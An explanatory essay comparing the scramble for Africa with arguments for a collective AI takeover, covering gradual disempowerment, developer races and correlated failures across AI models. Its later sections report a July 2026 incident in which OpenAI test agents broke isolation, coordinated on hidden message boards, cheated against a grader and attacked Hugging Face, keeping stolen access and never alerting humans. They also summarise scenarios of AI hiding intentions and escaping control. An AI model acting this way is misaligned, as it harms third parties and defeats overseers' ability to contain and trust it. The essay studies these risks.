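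Lebow's objection has limited force for most individual annexations in Africa because there were so many possible triggers. Hundreds of officers, traders and explorers were collecting treaties, and French officers in the western Sudan did not need an assassination to start a war. But the same trigger could succeed in one year and fail in another. Brazza's treaties, for example, would probably have failed in 1879.

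The objection is much stronger for the decisions that brought whole states into the contest. Britain's occupation of Egypt and Bismarck's change of mind about colonies each happened only once. In 1884 Bismarck had a colonial movement at home, an election in the autumn, and a chance to side with France against Britain. In another year he might have had one or two of these but not all three. If Germany had stayed out, Britain or France would probably still have taken Cameroon, but Italy might have lacked the example that made it want an empire. The agents who claimed particular places were easier to replace than the few events that changed a government's policy.

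### Evidence that could settle the question

Historians could learn more from the dates of orders than from the dates of treaties. For each territory, they would need to find out whether a second government had authorised somebody to claim it before hearing about the first claimant's plans. Hewett's mission meets this condition, but many other rivals might not. A count of those who do would give a much better idea of how common substitution was than a collection of famous races for territory.

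The most useful files may be those about land that governments decided not to take. If officials refused a territory because a rival already had it, their refusal is little evidence of what they would have done without the rival. If they refused because the land was worthless or too expensive to conquer, that is evidence against the idea that they would have taken what another power left. Historians would also need to trace the claims that governments disowned or gave up, and record whether another power picked them up within, say, ten years.

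The *Appendix for "Endogenous Colonial Borders"* would be a practical place to start, since it contains a case study of each of the 107 borders. Researchers could add the dates of rival expeditions and compare territories that had one European claimant with those that had several. They would have to separate the effect of rivalry from that of the land's value, because a rich river mouth would attract more claimants and more determined ones. Siam and Persia would be useful comparisons outside Africa, since each had more than one powerful neighbour and still kept its own government.

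If most territories had a second claimant who was coming anyway, the loss of almost any one agent, and probably of any one power, would seem unlikely to have stopped the partition. If most had only one claimant, or had rivals who were only reacting to each other, the partition would seem to have depended much more on individual agents and powers. Neither result would show what would have happened if France and Britain had settled their differences in 1880, because there was only one partition and they were rivals for most of it.

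## AI takeover as the joint result of many systems

An AI takeover is a lasting loss of human control over society to AI systems. In the best-known accounts, a single powerful system seizes control, but some AI researchers argue that many systems could together cause a takeover that no single system planned. Firms and governments, each for its own reasons, would hand over one task after another to AI systems until people could no longer reverse the handover.

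The collective version of the AI takeover argument has the same form as the claim that Europeans would have taken nearly all of Africa even if different people had taken each part. Its main proponents do not base it on African history. Comparing the two can help show what a collective takeover would require, but the events of the 1880s are not evidence that one will happen.

### Goals that are easy to measure

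Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential early account in *What failure looks like* (2019). It describes what might happen if developers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their users want. The first story starts from machine learning's strength at finding what works by trial and error. A campaign can learn this way which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

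Companies, police forces and legislatures therefore give AI systems measurable goals, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, in place of their real aims. Eventually the systems improve the numbers without achieving the aims, for instance by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. For a while people notice this and correct the measures. As society becomes too complicated for them to do this unaided, they automate the corrections too, again with measurable goals. Reformers then face opposition from millions of systems, each pursuing something simple, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

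Christiano's second story begins in training, where developers search through a huge number of possible behaviours and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because performing well would gain it influence. Testing for good behaviour might select only systems that are good at appearing well behaved. These systems would remain useful as long as humans could recover from their failure. After that, a war or a cyberattack might cause a few systems to fail, and the disruption could push others into conditions they were not trained for. In a quieter ending, military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order.

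The pressure to pursue measurable goals resembles the general conditions behind the partition, because it affects many institutions at once. The spreading failures are closer to a chain reaction. Investors who learn about their companies only from AI advisers would be in a similar position to the French ministers who depended on officers in the western Sudan for information about the wars those officers had started. But the ministers could still reject an officer's actions, as they did with Galliéni's treaty in 1881, whereas Christiano describes a world in which that power is gone.

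Christiano admits that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". A border just south of Maradi was also highly unlikely in 1880, but the improbability of one border or scenario is little evidence of how likely partition or catastrophe is as a whole. Christiano did not think catastrophe as a whole was likely either. In the discussion beneath the post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

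### Competition that continues whoever acts

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that some processes tend to continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

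His main example is the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and it works so well that it replaces most managers. Companies that don't adopt it lose business. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, improve the software and replace their remaining workers. Regulators can't follow what is happening, and nobody can easily prove harm in court because goods are plentiful and cheap. When the companies no longer need people, they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

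Critch then varies the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and business moves from countries with strict regulation to more lenient ones. He attributes the shared ending to competitive pressure, which rewards faster production no matter who provides it. One could say that many agents together destroyed humanity, with none primarily responsible, or that competition gradually excluded humans from control. Critch considers these descriptions complementary, much as Jackson and Pettit thought that the boiling water and the molecule both explained the cracked flask. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that in such cases market roles explain more than particular firms do.

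The two descriptions suggest different remedies. If the problem is the agents, developers should make each system care about human survival, whereas if it is competition, governments and firms need ways to reduce the pressure. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable, and adds that changing everyone's plans is sometimes easier than changing one participant's, since one person walking with a group may refuse to leave it.

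The variants illustrate the idea but cannot test it, because Critch wrote all of them with the same ending. Like a historian who explains the partition structurally, he would need to show that most plausible courses of events end the same way, including those in which shareholders or regulators resist. He accepts that competition can also improve safety, and cites research on industries in which firms raced to raise their standards.

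Some readers asked why a company would end up harming its own shareholders if its AI served them faithfully. Critch replied that boards would give up control a little at a time. At first an automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board, but this slows the company, so the board tells it to go ahead without checking. Other boards do the same, although all of them would prefer a general agreement to stop giving up control. He noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Tiny losses of control could therefore become an almost total loss, but only if they compound and nobody repairs them.

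These boards are much like reluctant ministers such as Lord Salisbury, who could not go back to informal influence while France was making formal claims.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that society could drift away from human interests "without any coordinated power-seeking", even while each AI system does what it was built to do. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. They do so partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they cannot work without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

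In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff or strict human oversight will lose to firms that do not. Workers then lose their wages, and so their influence as consumers. This happens faster when people and firms expect automation, because they stop investing in skills that machines may soon replace. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity would not mean that wages will stay high. People might stay comfortable but lose their say over the economy, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI companies can pay more.

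Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens' consent less. A government that taxed AI profits and relied on automated police would need it even less. Cultural ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, and ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation even if the people who held them did not survive.

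The paper argues that using the state to correct the economy, or culture to restrain the state, can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government that taxes automated companies and pays every citizen an income prevents poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

Each of the main explanations of the partition has a counterpart in this account. Competition between firms and between states is a shared condition. As with the 40 imaginary territories, adding firms gives little protection if the same pressure acts on all of them. A particular bank's decision to automate its lending would be a separate event, as contingent as a treaty on the Niger. But that decision also puts other banks at a greater disadvantage if they wait, which is how a chain reaction starts. In Granovetter's terms, some banks would automate unprompted and others only after several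 competitors had done so.

Kulveit and colleagues also write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The whole argument depends on this claim about substitution. It is plausible for a firm with many competitors, but less so for a large state that can protect its own market or a profession that controls who may practise. As the case of Ethiopia shows, a second actor does not always take over when the first fails.

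*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after systems are in use, through managing their integration into society and making sure people's needs are met. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) expects smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption to accumulate until society collapses, a scenario Jedlička (2026) examines in detail in *Why do we need social singularity?* She gives more weight to a final breakdown than Kulveit and colleagues, who think people could lose control without one.

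### The view that takeover needs a plan

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot choose what goals an AI system ends up with, because they grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece. They say a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, would pursue strange goals of its own. Humans would be in its way, or made of materials it could use. Knowing that humans might switch it off, it would hide its intentions until it could win. The book illustrates this with a story about a single system, Sable, which escapes from its developer and prepares in secret.

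On this view, slow changes in firms and governments matter much less than the capabilities and goals of the most powerful system. Such a system would not need to wait for institutions to hand over power. Several such systems might bargain with one another and leave humans out. Like Critch, though, Yudkowsky and Soares treat developers as interchangeable in one respect. They think any developer that builds a superintelligence with present methods will cause the same disaster.

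In 2019, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman raised a related objection to Christiano's account. He thought the story would have to end with AI systems controlling the means of coercion, but that readers would wrongly imagine a takeover without force. He also thought a partial loss of control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would soon lose everything else.

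Christiano acknowledged that he had left the end state unclear, and said that a robot takeover might follow within about a year. But he thought the important failure would come earlier, while people could still act, and that systems would find easier ways to win than a war against a united humanity. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a world that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, where humans could not take the work back because nearly everyone doing it would oppose them.

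Many separate decisions could put AI systems in charge of most work, but the result is a takeover only if humans can't reverse those decisions later. To answer Shulman's objection, proponents of the collective view have to explain what would prevent a reversal. It could be armed systems, dependence on machines for food and power, or opposition from the people who profit, none of which requires a plan made in advance. In one of Critch's variants, governments could shut down the automated companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. The two views therefore differ less about how a takeover ends than about how it begins.

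Shulman also suggested a mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's automated army stays under human control. That would resemble a partition that left several large African states independent. Even if some societies would lose control, it does not follow that nearly all of them would.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned systems might govern better and even give people more effective control over their circumstances. This objection rests partly on values, since a person who thinks self-government matters for its own sake could still object to rule by a wise machine. It also depends on people being able to tell in advance that the machine was aligned, and having some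 remedy if they were mistaken.

Another suggestion is to give everyone an AI that faithfully represents their interests. One commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, argued that a system built to act as part of its user would address the problem fairly directly, while another pointed out that the paper argues otherwise. Kulveit has replied that firms and governments, not private individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Systems that faithfully serve those institutions may help them escape human influence, because the institutions serve people less well than they seem to. He doubts that a government-supervised AI adviser would be free to tell citizens how to force through a radical reform of the government.

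Incomes need not collapse with wages if people own shares in automated companies or the state taxes those companies. This is an effective reply to the prediction of mass poverty. Kulveit doubts that an ordinary shareholder could keep a stake in a rapidly changing economy through an index fund, but the more basic difficulty is political. The right to a dividend is worth something only while a government enforces it, and the paper argues that governments would have less reason to do so.

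*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* proposes dealing with the problems as they emerge. This also has some merit, because a gradual process gives more warning than a coup. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the institutions people would use to respond would be changing at the same time, for example as companies paid for lobbying and shaped public opinion. They suggest measuring human influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and taxing AI revenue. They expect most such limits to work only temporarily, since a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others.

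A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, observed that people sometimes act against their immediate incentives. Jedlička makes a more general criticism, arguing that gradual scenarios assume technology develops by its own logic and that feedback can only make matters worse. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. He also contrasts the search for general laws with the study of unique events.

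He is right that the scenarios include too little about opposition, and the partition supports his point. Rivalry sped up the scramble in the 1880s, but for years it kept Morocco independent because each power obstructed the others. His criticism that societies slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition is less fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and the use of AI to suppress unrest. They expect resistance to lose, but they give more reasons to think it would be difficult than to think it would fail nearly everywhere.

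*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* accepts that gradual disempowerment is a danger but notes that faster and more dramatic disasters could happen first. In that case, gradual disempowerment would matter mainly in futures that avoided those disasters.

### Would a rival make up for one developer's restraint?

Besides AI systems and the institutions that use them, the actors include AI developers, who are few enough that a single company's decision could matter. The usual counterargument is that if one company slows down to work on safety, its customers and investors will move to a competitor, which will soon release a similar system. The world then gets the same technology from a company that may be less careful. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses a stronger form of this argument as a premise, which is that if it is possible to build AI capable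 of disempowering humanity, someone will build it because of incentives and coordination problems.

In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had that month dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Such a policy makes sense if a rival would quickly do the work instead. But if every developer adopts it, none of those in a close race will pause, even when all of them think they should.

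Five months later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the United States to back an international effort to make a pause possible, but did not ask for a pause itself. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Danny Sawyer of Google, who also signed, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

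In September, after incidents that included the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models were much weaker, but now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman also agreed to adopt one of Amodei's proposals, to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with access like an employee's. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

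Anthropic then slowed down somewhat on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. Smaller research projects continued, and the company was moving engineers from capabilities to safety. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, but they did not announce a matching delay.

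This is some evidence against the strictest version of the substitution argument, in which competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. Anthropic's shares also rose 16 percent that day, although a broker's favourable rating and the company's inclusion in a stock index may have helped. But six weeks is short, and nobody yet knows whether competitors will use the time to gain ground. In the partition of Africa, the test was whether a second government had sent someone before it heard about the first claimant. For AI, it would be whether rivals had already committed to training similar models, and on what schedule. If they had, one company's delay would change little except who came first, but if they were hurrying mainly because of Anthropic, it could slow them too.

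Restraint can spread in the same way as expansion. Suppose two of five developers will each slow down once one other has, and the remaining three will do so once two, three and four others have, respectively. None will slow down unless another does first, but if one of the first two is willing to start, the other four will follow. If instead each developer will slow down only after the other four have, no one will follow a single volunteer, and they need an agreement that binds all five at once.

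A private agreement among competitors to slow down might be illegal. UA.News reports that it could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Amodei wants legislation, including an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help improve its successors. Critics suspect that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to continue, so it would weaken the substitution argument more for domestic competitors than for foreign ones.

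### Where the comparison with Africa fails

European governments wanted territory, or were at least willing to keep what their agents had taken. A parliament could ratify a treaty, and a minister could send troops or recall them. In the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues, no AI system has to want control, and possibly no one ever decides to claim it. AI developers are more like the European states, since they have leaders who make plans. But they want revenue and better models, and most say they want humans to stay in charge.

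European states also recognised one another's claims, so with a few agreements they could divide huge areas that none of them had occupied. Companies do not divide up the economy like this. Several can sell AI to the same hospital, and a contract with one does not prevent the hospital from switching to another. The nearest equivalent in this literature is a variant of Critch's story in which three automated organisations agree to split the Earth, and the space above it, into sectors. By then the systems are bargaining like governments, so the story is much closer to a takeover by a coalition with a plan.

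Most of the people who lost control of Africa had no part in the decision to partition it, and the ministers in London and Paris did not expect to live under colonial rule. In a collective AI takeover, the executives and officials who delegate to machines would eventually lose control along with everyone else. They therefore have a reason to stop delegating that the ministers did not have to stop the partition, though it is a weak reason for executives who expect to make their money and retire before the harm arrives.

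Land is also easier to measure than control. Historians can check on a map whether European states claimed 90 percent of Africa by 1914. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers lack external reference points for measuring how well many institutions serve people. Without an agreed measure, a prediction of "human disempowerment" could seem to come true if people had merely delegated a great deal to AI.

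Most of Africa was independent again by the mid-1970s, partly because colonial governments could not function without African soldiers, clerks and workers. An AI takeover would last by definition, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would last because the new rulers would no longer need the people they ruled.

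## Do AI systems act independently of one another?

Accidents across many AI systems average out only if the systems fail for separate reasons, which may not be the case. Many systems in use are copies of one model, so they share its flaws. Different companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models may share flaws too. Systems that communicate can also influence one another, even if they started out different.

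Copies of a language model don't always behave identically, because a model usually generates text partly at random and each copy has its own instructions and record of what has happened so far. But two copies differ much less than two French officers in the western Sudan did. If one copy tends to cheat when given an impossible task, the others very probably have the same tendency, although some may never be given one.

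### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can look for shared flaws by checking whether models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues ran this check on 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, and compared how 20 models rated résumés. On one of the leaderboards, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 percent of the time.

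Some of this agreement is easy to explain. Two models from Meta, one of which seems to build on the other, agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent, although nobody has publicly said they are related. Agreement that close suggests an undisclosed connection rather than separate training that happened to converge. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. If that continues, companies that all buy the best models will have less variety than the number of brands suggests.

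An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had guessed among these at random, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share averaged roughly 60 percent and varied fairly evenly across questions, from about 23 to 100 percent.

Shared mistakes make it less useful to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. If 15 models each had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, their majority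 would be right 99.6 percent of the time.

Similar training is probably not the only reason for these results. Even students from different schools can choose the same tempting wrong answer in an exam. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to fail together, which might explain some of their extra agreement. And exam answers are only indirect evidence of what models would do if they controlled a company's accounts or a power station.

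### Conventions that no single model preferred

Models can also come to agree by interacting with one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested groups of 24 to 200 agents, each a copy of a language model that made its own choices. The experimenters repeatedly paired agents at random and asked both to choose a name from the same list. The two agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points otherwise, and then each saw the other's choice. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

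The groups still settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when agents without any history showed no preference between them. This bias came from how agents responded to earlier successes and failures, so testing one agent alone would have missed it. When the researchers added enough agents that always used a different name, the whole group switched. The number needed depended on the model and on the name already in use.

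Nearly all the agents in a group predictably ended up using the same name, but it was hard to predict which one. However, the rules rewarded agreement, and no name was worth more than another. Agents that stood to lose something by agreeing might have been harder to sway.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger group of agents began to interact by accident in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

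OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident mainly to the internal model.

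The agents ran on the same model and also faced a common problem. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets could not be exploited in the way the instructions required, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. They believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating, though OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked.

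### Did the agents decide separately?

Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined. Participation had been about 20 percent until one agent confirmed that a way of getting data out of Hugging Face worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their recorded reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several:

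| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts may contain errors, because the investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents had a reason that concerned their own task, and only a minority mentioned orders or helping others. Many agents seem to have come to the same conclusion separately, though they did so within hours of the same news, and agents on the board had been discussing the grader for more than two days. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However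 task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents influenced others more directly. One coordinating agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. A second agent promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task, then tried to delay for two hours. A third told the second agent to keep its promise because the results would help hundreds of others, and the second agent appears to have gone ahead.

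Communication and similarity probably both mattered. The agents learned from the board that an attack was possible, and because most of them were copies with similar problems, they reacted in the same way. In the threshold model, their thresholds were probably close together, so one success was enough to get nearly all of them to act. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the same news to copies that could not see what the others were doing.

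The investigators did not separately study the 500 or so board users that stayed out of the attack, but timing seems to explain why many of them took no part. The 533 established users supplied at least 480 of the attackers, so the other 670 or so supplied at most about 220. Many of those 670 had presumably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it. Tens of thousands of agents in the test never appeared on the main board, so the 90 percent figure applies only to agents in contact with the rest.

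Few agents refused outright. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. The agent that had first found a way in vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data, because it considered that social engineering. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

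### Discoveries that happened more than once

The events before the attack come close to a replay. Agents used an earlier message board in June, and OpenAI says it erased all the messages on 6 July. It launched new agents the next day, and by the following afternoon some of them were leaving messages again. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about this new board started another, which became the main one.

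The agents would therefore very probably have found another way to communicate even if the founder of the main board had been missing. However, the replay was not clean, because the agents had the same kind of task and used much of the same software.

Even the agents had trouble telling copying from independent discovery. When others began to post, the founder of the main board apparently thought they had all discovered messaging at the same time, although its own message had inspired many of them. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox that nobody used, and a few hours later another apparently had the same idea independently. The second version spread, and at least one later agent clearly copied it.

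### Nearly all or nearly none

When AI systems' choices are strongly linked, each choice can be easier to guess from the others, while the number of systems that make it can be harder to predict. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 50 percent chance of joining a harmful activity. If they choose independently, the number that join will almost always be close to 500.

Now suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that training has given the model a disposition to join. If it has, each copy joins with a probability of 95 percent, and if it hasn't, with a probability of 5 percent. Before anyone knows about the disposition, each copy still has a 50 percent chance of joining:

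| | Separate choices | One shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given copy joins | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two copies choose alike | 50% | 90.5% |
| Likely number that join | 469 to 531 | About 950 or about 50 |
| Chance that at least 900 join | Almost 0% | 50% |

As with the condition that all 40 imaginary territories shared, adding more copies doesn't help, but using different models can help prevent a near-total result. If the company used ten different models, with 100 copies of each, and each model had a separate 50 percent chance of having the disposition, at least 900 copies would join only if all ten models had it. The chance of that is about 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one model has the disposition rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. Variety therefore reduces the risk if the harm requires nearly all the systems, but increases it if a hundred are enough.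 The studies of shared mistakes suggest that ten real models would not be fully independent, so using them would protect less against a near-total result than this calculation implies.

### One correction for many systems

A shared cause can also let developers prevent many harmful acts at once. In the example, lowering the chance of the disposition from 50 to 5 percent would reduce the average number of copies that join from 500 to 95. If the copies chose for separate reasons, correcting one would not change the other 999.

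Testing is easier for the same reason. If a developer tests one copy and it joins in, the chance that the model has the disposition rises from 50 to 95 percent. A minister who interviewed one colonial officer would have learned much less about the others. But the developer's inference assumes that copies behave the same way in tests as in use.

After the incident, a single decision by OpenAI deactivated the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists planned changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment audits, as well as tighter security.

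Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. They included all eleven that the investigators' AI system ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know what stopped them. Erasing the earlier messages had been much less effective, because the agents still had the same dispositions, the same impossible tasks and most of their means of communication. Removing one coordinator might have achieved little for the same reason.

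A correction can also go wrong for every copy at once. If developers accidentally train a model to hide a bad disposition, all its copies may hide it. AI monitors can share the flaws of the systems they watch. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. A second monitor of the same kind would have added little protection.

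### How far the tests bear on takeover

The agents in the July incident were trying to pass a test. Their recorded reasoning gives no sign that they wanted lasting control over people, and the investigators were not allowed to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents worked under reduced safeguards, many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and an OpenAI researcher said that earlier training had taught them to collaborate in some settings. Companies using AI for ordinary work can avoid some of these conditions.

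AI systems in the wider economy also have different owners and conflicting instructions. A bank and its regulator might both use copies of the same model, the bank to find gaps in the rules and the regulator to close them. The copies would then work against each other because they share a disposition to follow instructions. But if they also shared a tendency to trust other copies, or to hide their mistakes from people, the regulator's system could fail in the cases where the bank most needed supervision.

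These findings are a reason not to expect the faults of many AI systems to cancel out. They are much weaker evidence about which disposition the systems would share, since a tendency to refuse harmful requests could spread through a million copies just as a tendency to cheat could. A near-total takeover by systems that act alike would require a disposition that favours taking or keeping control to appear in models from several developers and survive attempts to correct it. The July evidence comes almost entirely from one developer's internal model during a single week. The gradual takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not need such a disposition, because competition could link the decisions of firms and governments instead.
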